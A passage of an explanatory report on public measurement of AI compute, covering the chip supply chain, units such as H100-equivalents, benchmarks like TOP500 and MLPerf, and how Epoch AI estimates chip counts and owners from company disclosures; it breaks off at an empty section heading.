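# Public measurement of AI compute and its supply chain, and the risk of depending on a single source

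## What compute is, how it is made, and who knows how much there is

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most of the calculations in both can be done at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that this is why AI chips (or accelerators), whose circuits do many calculations in parallel, handle the work far better than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Data centres hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

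It is hard to find out how many AI chips exist. Public data on the total "can be fragmented and incomplete", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps open databases on AI, and its own estimate is the usual reference. In June 2026 it estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide through the end of 2025 came to 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This unit converts a mix of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic rate. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre by compute in Epoch AI's records, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

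The figure goes out of date quickly. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If growth continued at that rate through 2026, the stock would be above 50 million by the end of the year. The existing counts are also imprecise. For most individual chips and quarters, the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

People with very different aims want to know how many AI chips there are, where they are, and who has them. A company about to sign a multi-year contract for chips or cloud capacity wants to know whether supply will loosen before the contract ends. Investors want to know whether companies are building faster than their finances can support. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third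 quarter. Grid planners need to know how many megawatts data centers will require, where, and when. Export-control officials need to know how many chips have reached China, but a count of smuggled chips covers only part of the compute available to Chinese customers, who can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit this. People who want limits on AI training perhaps have the clearest need, because such limits can't be enforced without measuring compute.

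### From design to use

Nvidia designs the B300, a chip that first shipped in mid-2025, and knows how many it has sold and to which immediate customers. Outsiders see the company's reported data-centre revenue, which was $131.4 billion for the three quarters to October 2025. Of that, $111.0 billion came from computing products and the rest from networking equipment. Nvidia gives no consistent split by chip model, though Epoch AI finds many hints in the commentary that comes with Nvidia's earnings.

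Google sets the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, and Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Both companies therefore know how many TPUs are made, but Google does not disclose the number. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026.

The design then goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer (a "foundry") that makes the logic part of nearly all leading AI chips on silicon wafers. TSMC knows how many wafers each customer has booked, but outsiders have to infer it. The foundry's total output is of limited help to them because the same production lines also make chips for phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025.

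High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside a logic die to feed it data at great speed. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the earlier H200. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each knows its own shipments but has to guess how much the other two ship. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on components, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described all three suppliers as effectively sold out. HBM uses the same factory capacity as ordinary computer memory, so even a PC maker with no interest in AI has reason to follow how much HBM is made.

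Packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's CoWoS process, they sit next to each other on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Hardly anyone outside AI needs CoWoS, and the four designers still take 80–85% of the supply, so packaging volume is a much better indicator of AI chip output than wafer volume. TSMC makes and packages the logic dies for both Nvidia and Google's partner, so it probably knows more than any other company about how many AI chips are finished outside China, though it has no particular reason to know where they go next.

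The chips go into servers. Most chips of the B300's generation ship in racks of 72, which Nvidia sometimes sells whole and other firms often assemble. Dell and Supermicro are two of the larger AI server companies. This matters for counting because a chip vendor books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer can be an assembler rather than the eventual operator. The assembler knows where the servers are going, while outsiders have customs records and some press reports of prices.

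Installation takes further weeks or months, so installed capacity, meaning chips in place and powered, always trails chips sold while the market is growing. Only the data centre's operator knows the installed number exactly, and everyone else has to estimate it from satellite images and construction permits. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres this way, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

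The electricity company meters the site's load hour by hour but cannot tell from this what the chips are doing. An outsider who has seen the site's permit knows its maximum load. Actual consumption at these sites averages 60–80% of capacity, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to what the computing equipment can draw, so a figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the site's maximum load, its average consumption or the computing equipment alone.

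The last stage is use. The owner may run its own models on the chips or rent them out, and a cloud company that rents them out sees how busy they are. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all except Meta have a cloud business. But owners and users are often different firms. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, while much of Google's is unavailable to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because other firms or other parts of Google have it. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it on to its own customers, so adding up what each company says it "has" would count some chips two or three times.

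How a laboratory uses its share of compute is the hardest thing to find out. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute. Many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones, which people most want to know about.

### Where the public figures come from

Outsiders draw on four kinds of source.

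| Kind of source | Who pays | Who can inspect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | The company itself | Financial auditors, for revenue; usually no outsider, for chip counts given in speeches |
| Paid analyst firms | Subscribers and clients, such as investors and firms in the industry | The firm's own staff, plus clients as far as the contract allows |
| Open research groups | Donors, and clients who commission research | Anyone, where the group posts its data and code |
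| Government statistics | Taxpayers | Anyone, for the general method; official staff only, for individual firms' returns |

Revenue is the most reliable figure in any of these estimates, because listed companies must report it and face penalties for errors. Disclosing chip counts is mostly voluntary. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. But Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so the comparable Blackwell number was 3 million. Other firms are more forthcoming, at least in part. Amazon has disclosed volumes for its Trainium2 chip, and the annual report of the Chinese designer Cambricon gives total units produced and sold.

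Paid analysts fill the gaps with factory visits, supplier interviews and their own models, and they don't always agree. Epoch AI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the price of one Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, at $3.2–3.5 million, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million. A common way to estimate chip numbers is to divide revenue by price, so using HSBC's figure would give 23–35% more chips for the same revenue. The public can't find out which firm was closer or why their estimates differ.

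Open research groups have the advantage of publishing their reasoning, and Epoch AI's licence lets anyone copy and reuse its data. But Epoch AI says that it relies significantly on the part of paid analysts' work that becomes public, and that its own work "should not be viewed as a substitute for proprietary industry research". If the analysts stopped sharing, the open estimates would get worse.

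Governments, unlike the others, can compel disclosure. Importers must declare what they bring in, but the customs categories are much too broad to isolate AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips and reports $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue for nearly the same twelve months was $47.5 billion, less than a sixth of that total even if all of it had crossed a border under that code. The series also ended at 2023, although the page is dated March 2026. Epoch AI got more out of customs data by combining it with figures for domestic production. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

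Officials may have no data of their own on computing capacity. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted the growth of AI computing clusters in different countries, it used data from Epoch AI and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Similar numbers from a central bank, a research institute and an analyst firm may therefore all come from a single estimate.

### Four terms and how to test them

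That possibility is why "independent" needs a stricter meaning than "published by somebody else". A source is *independent* of another if it could still produce its figure without the other, and if nobody with a stake in the figure can change, delay or withhold it. Testing the first condition means tracing each figure back to the raw observations behind it, such as invoices, customs forms or satellite images, and checking whether the two figures share any. The Federal Reserve's cluster chart and Epoch AI's database fail this test when compared with each other. A satellite-based estimate of a data centre's compute is more independent of Nvidia's accounts, but not fully, because Epoch AI usually converts megawatts into compute by assuming that the site runs the best-selling chips, and that assumption relies on sales data. Testing the second condition means reading contracts and lists of funders.

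A figure is *shared* if everyone who has to act on it gets it at the same time and in the same detail. An analyst's subscription report is not shared, because only subscribers get it. A free download is shared if no client got the numbers earlier or in more detail. It is fair to ask whether any client did when a group both publishes openly and sells research, as Epoch AI does.

A published number is *auditable* if a competent outsider can reproduce it from the underlying records. Checking those records is harder than rerunning the calculation. Anyone can rerun the code behind the Nvidia estimates, but the public cannot check the split between chip models that goes into it, because Nvidia has the sales records. Data can be auditable without being public. For example, a statistical office can keep each firm's return secret and still let an inspector, under oath, compare the returns with the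 total.

A *dominant source* is a single holder of data on which a market or government relies because nobody else can check or replace it. Suppose the holder changed its figure by a fifth or stopped publishing. If users wouldn't notice before they acted on the number and couldn't get it elsewhere in time, the source is dominant, even if it is honest. Nvidia is close to being a dominant source for its sales by chip model, as is TSMC for packaging orders. The size of the source matters little. Epoch AI is tiny compared with either company, and its past data would survive in other people's copies, but if the updates stopped, the Federal Reserve would have no obvious place to get data for the next version of its chart.

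## Choosing what to count and testing what the hardware delivers

A second source can check Epoch AI's totals only if both count the same thing. The right measure of "AI compute" depends on the question. Statisticians can count the chips that vendors have sold, the chips that a company owns, the chips that are running, or the chips available to a particular laboratory, and can express any of these in operations per second or megawatts. They can also count wafers, further up the supply chain.

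| Quantity | Question | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | How fast is the world's stock growing? | Treating chips in transit, or chips that owners have scrapped, as working |
| Chips owned | Which companies control the hardware? | Counting a cloud company's chips again under its tenant |
| Chips installed | How much can run today? | Counting announced sites as finished ones |
| Chips used | How much does each laboratory have to work with? | Adding rented chips to the world total; assuming that every chip is busy |
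| Peak operations per second | How do different chips add up? | Mixing number formats; treating the peak as the delivered speed |
| Megawatts of IT power | How much electricity does the computing equipment need? | Rating old, inefficient chips as highly as new ones |
| Wafers per month | How many chips can the factories make next? | Assuming that every wafer becomes working AI chips |

### Sold, owned, installed and used

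Sales are the easiest to estimate because vendors report revenue. Epoch AI counts a chip when its vendor delivers it, so unsold stock is left out. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which matters little while the cumulative total is growing fast. The total has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of it, so the total would barely change even if owners had scrapped all of them. If growth were 30% a year, the same chips would make up 46% of the total, and a count that ignored retirements would be a poor guide to what is running.

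In its ownership data, Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate database, with estimates of how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference. Adding figures from the two databases together counts rented chips twice.

The term "owner" also needs a definition. Outside investors or developers own part of some of xAI's data centres, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI still attributes the compute to the technology company because it wants to know who controls it. It advises against using its figures for financial analysis. A bank, for example, would need a different count to know which chips it could seize after a default.

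When people ask how much compute exists, most probably mean installed capacity, which is easy to inflate with announcements. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered 825 entries on large computing systems from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches, and kept 470 for analysis. The entries they removed included 113 systems that were only planned as of March 2025 and 92 possible duplicates.

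"Used" is ambiguous too. A laboratory may have access to 100,000 chips while many of them sit idle, waiting for data or repairs. Epoch AI's user estimates measure access, not how busy the chips are.

### H100-equivalents and rival units

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents with this formula:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, and $r_i$ is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations one such chip can perform per second. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored in eight binary digits, which are less precise than longer numbers but quicker to process. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication, whereas the higher "sparse" rates in some advertisements assume it can skip some zeros. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because companies now use them widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.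 It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. For chips that don't support 8-bit numbers, it uses the 16-bit rate.

Suppose company A has 20,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips and 60,000 of the older Trillium TPUs, while company B has 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI rates a TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* gives Trillium's peak as 1,836 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each Trillium is worth about 0.93 H100-equivalents. Company A therefore has 46,000 + 55,800 = 101,800 H100-equivalents, 13% more than company B.

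But arithmetic often isn't what limits a chip's speed. To write each word or part of a word, a language model's chips have to read the model's numbers from memory, and when they serve only a few users at a time, they spend most of their time waiting for those numbers. For this kind of work, memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read per second) may be a better weight. A TPUv7 reads 7.4 terabytes per second, according to Briefly's *TPU v7, Google's answer to Nvidia's Blackwell is nearly here*. Lynskey gives 1.64 for Trillium, and *NVIDIA H100 SXM5* gives 3.35 for the H100.

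| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 101,800 | 90,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 246,400 | 301,500 |

Company B is now ahead by 22%, with the same hardware.

The think tank IFP describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with the same logic die but larger, more advanced memory, which makes it better at inference. In Epoch AI's data, an H200 still counts as exactly one H100-equivalent.

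Ranking by power can go wrong in another way. The same data rate the A100, an older Nvidia chip, at 400 watts and about 0.32 H100-equivalents, while an H100 draws up to 700 watts. A fleet of 100,000 A100s therefore needs 40 megawatts for its chips alone and provides about 32,000 H100-equivalents. A fleet of 50,000 H100s needs 35 megawatts and provides 50,000. A grid planner should worry more about the A100s, while someone interested in AI training should worry more about the H100s. (These are megawatts for chips. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling roughly double the figure.)

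The number format can also matter. Epoch AI argues that it usually doesn't, because halving the number of bits tends to double the peak rate on any chip. That seems right for most comparisons, but the exceptions can be large. IFP estimated that if China got no chips through exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute made in 2026 as China, depending on whether IFP used the 8-bit or the 4-bit rate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

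No unit suits everybody, so a public data system should publish the number of chips of each model along with its totals. Epoch AI's table, for example, gives the estimated number of A100s for each quarter next to their H100-equivalents and rated power, so a reader who prefers memory bandwidth can recompute the total in a few minutes.

Wafers are the most useful unit for forecasts because production of a wafer starts months before anyone can install the finished chip. Converting wafers into chips requires knowing the size of each die and the share of dies that work, and manufacturers know that share much better than anyone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts logic and packaging in wafers but high-bandwidth memory in dollars, so a jump in memory prices would look like a jump in supply unless readers adjust for price.

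### How far peak rates are from delivered performance

All of these units come from specification sheets. How quickly a machine does real work also depends on its memory, network and software, and it can fall far short of its theoretical peak. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it achieved 2.198 exaflops, or 80% of its peak, on a test called Linpack. On HPCG, a test that moves much more data, it achieved 0.022 exaflops, less than 1% of its peak. It ranked first on both tests. On a third test, which allows less precise arithmetic and so is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, while the American machine El Capitan reached 16.7.

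A performance benchmark shows such differences by running the same workload on different machines under common rules. Benchmarks don't measure how many chips exist, but if the chips have been counted, benchmark results can replace the peak rates in the formula above. The total then describes what the hardware can deliver on that workload. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the benchmark is, especially who sets the rules, who enters, who can rerun the results and how much vendors can tune for the test.

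### The TOP500

The organisers of the TOP500 have ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993 and publish a new list every June and November. Their main test is Linpack, in which a machine solves a huge system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Any operator may enter. Entrants run the test themselves, and they may tune the software and choose the problem size that gives the best score. Linpack is public, but outsiders mostly have to trust the reported scores because rerunning a test requires access to the machine. The US government, for example, uses El Capitan for nuclear weapons work.

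Because the list has used one test for three decades, it is very good for comparing scientific computers over time but much less useful for AI, which needs 16-bit or shorter numbers. Pilz and colleagues compared Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. Eagle is only about 27% faster on Linpack, but its peak 8-bit rate is nearly seven times as high.

The bigger problem is that entry is voluntary. The list is roughly what The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* calls "the five hundred machines that happened to submit". Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that most of the large cloud companies don't compete, so Eagle is unusual in being listed. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies stay out because running Linpack takes machines and engineers away from work that earns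 money, and because they don't want competitors to know how large their largest systems are. xAI's Colossus isn't on the list, though it was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025.

China's record on the list shows how voluntary entry can distort a statistic. CDRinfo reported that in late 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems and the United States had 118. The leading Chinese centres then stopped submitting new machines. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates this to around 2021, Pilz and colleagues to 2022, and Reuters to 2023. The disagreement isn't very surprising, because centres don't have to announce that they have stopped submitting, and their old machines stay on the list until faster ones displace them.

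The centres had reason to avoid publicity. The US government had put export restrictions on the Sunway supercomputing centre in Wuxi and on the manufacturer Sugon, and Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit. Two very large machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known only through scientific papers. Data Center Dynamics gives estimates of 1.05 and 1.3 exaflops for their sustained performance. If those are right, both would have ranked in the top five in June 2026.

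LineShine appeared at number one that same month. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become less risky because the machine uses only Chinese designs, so Washington has no foreign parts to cut off, and because its builders reportedly used no public money. But in November 2026 TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been submitted, and that the list had only 27 new machines, by far the fewest ever.

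Owners enter their machines in the Top500 list when they gain from it, so the missing machines aren't a random sample, and a change in the list may reflect a change in politics more than in computing. In *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Chik quotes Dongarra as saying that the absences "alter the historical information that the list conveys". They also affect research that relies on the list. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) used it to measure each country's computing capacity from 1995 to 2024, and found that countries with more capacity publish more breakthrough papers that combine AI and supercomputing. The capacity figures leave out China's best machines in the later years and most of the American cloud, though the finding may well be correct.

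### MLPerf

MLPerf is much closer to what a buyer of AI hardware needs. MLCommons (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, has more than 125 member organisations. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that 8,192 of its chips took 2.02 minutes on the test based on DeepSeek-V3. The inference tests send requests to a system and measure how many it can handle within limits on accuracy and delay.

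Entrants choose between two divisions. The closed division requires everyone to run the same model, which allows what MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* calls an "apples-to-apples" comparison of hardware and software. The open division gives entrants more freedom to change the model, so a good score may be due more to the model than to the hardware. The rules also put products that customers can already buy or rent in a different category from "previews" of coming products. If a vendor enters a preview and the finished product doesn't match the score in a later round, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. Public counts of data centres could use a similar rule for announced capacity.

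Vendors play a large part in writing the tests. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* credits the new text-to-video test to a task force chaired by people from Nvidia and Krai, a benchmarking company. MLPerf does not meet the definition of independence given earlier, because companies with a stake in the results help choose the tests and vote on disputes. A 2024 copy of MLCommons' rules openly allows members of the review committee to vote even on matters that affect their own organisation's entry, because their competitors have votes too.

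Every entrant must review at least one rival's entry, with access to its code, and has about a week to file objections that cite the offending lines. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the entrants vote, with one vote per organisation. The committee's deliberations stay confidential, but the code and results become public at the end of the round. Members can still challenge results after that, and MLCommons sometimes corrects or withdraws them.

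Some entrants also face an audit, which Jiang (2022) describes in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, logs in to the entrant's machine, checks that the hardware and software match the entry, and reruns tests of the auditor's choice. By convention, the new result should be within 2% of the original.

The auditor also looks for cheating. A system could score well by replaying stored answers, so the auditor may ask the entrant to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. The system should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If its answers are still good, that would suggest it is replaying stored ones. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the software speeds up models outside the benchmark, since MLCommons forbids systems from detecting a test and changing their behavior during it.

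Vendors can still choose where to compete. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places in the inference round of April 2026, but The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found their results only partially comparable because they used different configurations, models and scenarios. Nvidia was the only one to enter every test. Google didn't enter its TPUv7, as Kim points out in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, and it had entered no TPU in the previous round either. A missing result could mean that a chip did badly in private tests or that its maker had other priorities.

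Legitimate tuning can also raise scores, and The Decoder reports a 2.7-fold gain from software alone. Such a gain wouldn't change the number of H100-equivalents, but it would make an earlier benchmark score out of date even though the chip is the same. Two rounds a year are rather few at this pace, so MLCommons opened a new version, MLPerf Endpoints, to rolling submissions in 2026. The tester sends requests over a network to any service that runs a model, and can therefore test a rented cloud service in the same way as a machine on the premises. The charts show only measured speeds, with no smooth line between them, because performance can drop sharply from one measured point to the next.

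Endpoints still doesn't verify speed per GPU, the number that would be most useful for weighting a chip count. CoreWeave, a cloud company, advertised 6,496 tokens (words or parts of words) per second per GPU from a July 2026 result. It calculated the figure by dividing the whole system's speed by its 68 GPUs, and had to label it as unverified.

### Benchmarks run by a single firm

SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose price for an Nvidia rack differed so much from HSBC's, runs a public inference benchmark called InferenceX. The firm sets the rules and decides what to test, so it has the advantage over MLPerf that it can cover a chip without waiting for the maker to enter. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives a result of $0.181 per million tokens for the TPUv7, compared with $0.222 for Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 for the B300. The TPUv7 is therefore 18% cheaper per token than the B200,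 although the two chips' peak 8-bit rates are within about 2% of each other.

That comparison holds for one setting: 8-bit arithmetic, long prompts, short answers and a speed of 100 tokens per second for each user. The ranking might be different with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips can also use. The cost per token also depends on an estimate of each chip's hourly cost. SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code, so anyone with access to the same chips can rerun the speed test, but the cost estimates are harder to check.

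SemiAnalysis also sells research on the companies whose chips it tests. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), written for paying subscribers shortly after Google's chip came out, discussed whether the chip could end Nvidia's dominance. This doesn't mean the benchmark is biased, and SemiAnalysis has a reputation to lose. But one company picks the models, settings and cost assumptions, and no rule requires rival vendors to review the code before a result appears. Vendors can also tune for the benchmark's published settings, just as they can for MLPerf's. AMD praises MLPerf for having a standard shaped by an open industry process "rather than by a single vendor or publisher". The point is fair, although AMD isn't a neutral judge, since it helped build Endpoints and sells its own chips.

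A public body could get most of the benefits of both approaches by renting the chips that vendors don't enter in MLPerf and running MLPerf's tests on them. It would have to label the results as unverified, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* would also bar it from comparing MLPerf scores with those from InferenceX. That rule makes sense as protection against misleading advertisements, but MLCommons would need to make an exception for a public statistics office, which would want to know whether the two benchmarks agree.

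## Estimating chip numbers and owners from public records

Knowing what one chip can do is of little use without knowing how many there are, and outsiders mostly have to infer that number from company reports. Epoch AI released a dataset of estimated chip sales in January 2026, one on chip owners in April, and one on chip users, covering five leading laboratories, in September. The later datasets draw on the earlier ones, so an error in the sales figures can carry over into the other two.

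### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation is a division. If the company earned revenue $R$ from AI computing products in a quarter, a share $s_i$ of it came from chip model $i$, and the average price was $p_i$, then the number of chips of that model is

$$n_i = \frac{R \, s_i}{p_i}$$

Nvidia reports $R$ every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data, 95–99% of $R$ comes from hardware. The shares come from Nvidia's earnings commentary. For the quarter to April 2025, for example, Nvidia attributed "nearly 70%" of this revenue to the Blackwell generation. Nvidia apparently never published sales figures for the H800 and A800, two chip versions made for China under US export rules, so Epoch AI infers them from China's share of data-centre sales, which was about 19% at the time.

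Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia has no price list for its recent flagship chips. Epoch AI uses $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024 and $33,000–42,000 for a B200, and calls the second range a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one. Press reports also tend to confuse the price of a bare chip with the price per chip of a complete server. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone. Nvidia sells both, so the right price to divide revenue by is somewhere in between.

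Suppose a vendor reports $40 billion of revenue from a single chip model, and the estimated average price is $30,000. Dividing revenue by price gives 1.33 million chips sold. If the true price is 25% higher, the number is 1.07 million, and if it's 25% lower, 1.78 million. The range is uneven (20% down, 33% up) because the price is the divisor. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, as a B200 is, the vendor has sold between 2.7 and 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

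Several inputs are uncertain at once, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. The published 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results. The simulation can't correct for bad guesses about the inputs.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps because Google doesn't sell them as a product with its own revenue line. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year and said that 65–70% of such revenue came from custom accelerators, which works out to $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed about $987 million of spending with Broadcom, and did so only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. To estimate the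 price of a chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its parts and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50–65%. For the TPUv7 this gives $9,800–14,700, with a median of $12,000. One research firm had estimated $8,000, a price at which the same money would buy 50% more chips.

The mix of chip models matters as much as the price. In late January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google switched from one TPU generation to the next. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their total compute by 36%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

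The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon reports selling 117,436 chips in 2025 across all product lines. Epoch AI subtracts the small chips sold for use in devices, which brought in 3.39 million yuan. At an estimated 471 yuan each, that is about 7,200 chips. This leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's AI chip for data centres, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. The 471 yuan estimate is uncertain because it assumes that all 25,042 chips Cambricon produced in 2024 were Siyuan 590s sold that year, largely because analysts had estimated 25,000–26,000. But doubling the number of small chips would lower the Siyuan 590 estimate by only 7%.

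For Huawei, Epoch AI adopts analysts' estimates, mainly SemiAnalysis's for the newer Ascend 910C. Its range for 2025 is 450,000–620,000 H100-equivalents. This seems too narrow, since analysts disagree widely about Huawei's output. Numbers from another firm, Bernstein, come to only about 390,000 by the same conversion.

### Scoring the estimates

Vendors occasionally disclose a chip count after outsiders have estimated it, which allows the estimate to be checked. The clearest case so far is Amazon's Trainium2. In early January 2026, Epoch AI put the total at 2.5 million chips. It had estimated how many were at two large Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held. On February 5, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number.

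The error probably came from the guess about the two campuses' share of the chips. Epoch AI still thinks the campuses had about a million of them at the end of 2025, which is over 70% of Amazon's figure but only 40% of the estimated 2.5 million. The effect on the world total was modest, because the 1.1 million overcounted Trainium2 chips amount to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the 15 million or more that Epoch AI had counted at the time.

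The estimates for Nvidia look better. Jensen Huang disclosed 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million (8% too high) and 2.54 million (15% too low). However, the Hopper estimate isn't much of a test, because it now matches Huang's figure partly by design. In January, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Correcting it alone would have produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI sensibly raised its price assumptions, and the count hardly changed.

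The price per chip remains unclear. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips, which would be enough for 5 million at that price. Rounding, server parts or a wrong split between chip generations could each explain some of the gap.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among individual companies, according to its *Methodology* for the owners data. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. Data centres bring in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is roughly 21% and Meta's is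 about 11%.

Capital spending provides a check. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's total investment, which is hard to believe in a year when Meta was expanding its AI data centres so quickly. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also allows for the discount that large buyers get. If hyperscalers make up a share $h$ of the market and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

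$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at one half and $d$ at 5–10%, this adds 3–6% to their chip counts.

Chip numbers are much easier to estimate when a company's filings are detailed, as CoreWeave's are. It disclosed 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the 290 added megawatts by the 197,000 added GPUs gives 1,472 watts per GPU, close to what an H100 needs together with its share of the server and network. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's overall sales mix. It estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 758,000–805,000. At typical rental prices, that many chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. A range of 3% either way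 still seems too narrow, since CoreWeave may not have bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers.

Epoch AI's split of AMD's chips among customers rests mainly on one estimate for 2024 by the research firm Omdia, which put Meta's share of AMD's main AI chip at about half. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google is the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total. TPUs make up 3.1–4.5 million of Google's H100-equivalents.

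### How the error grows

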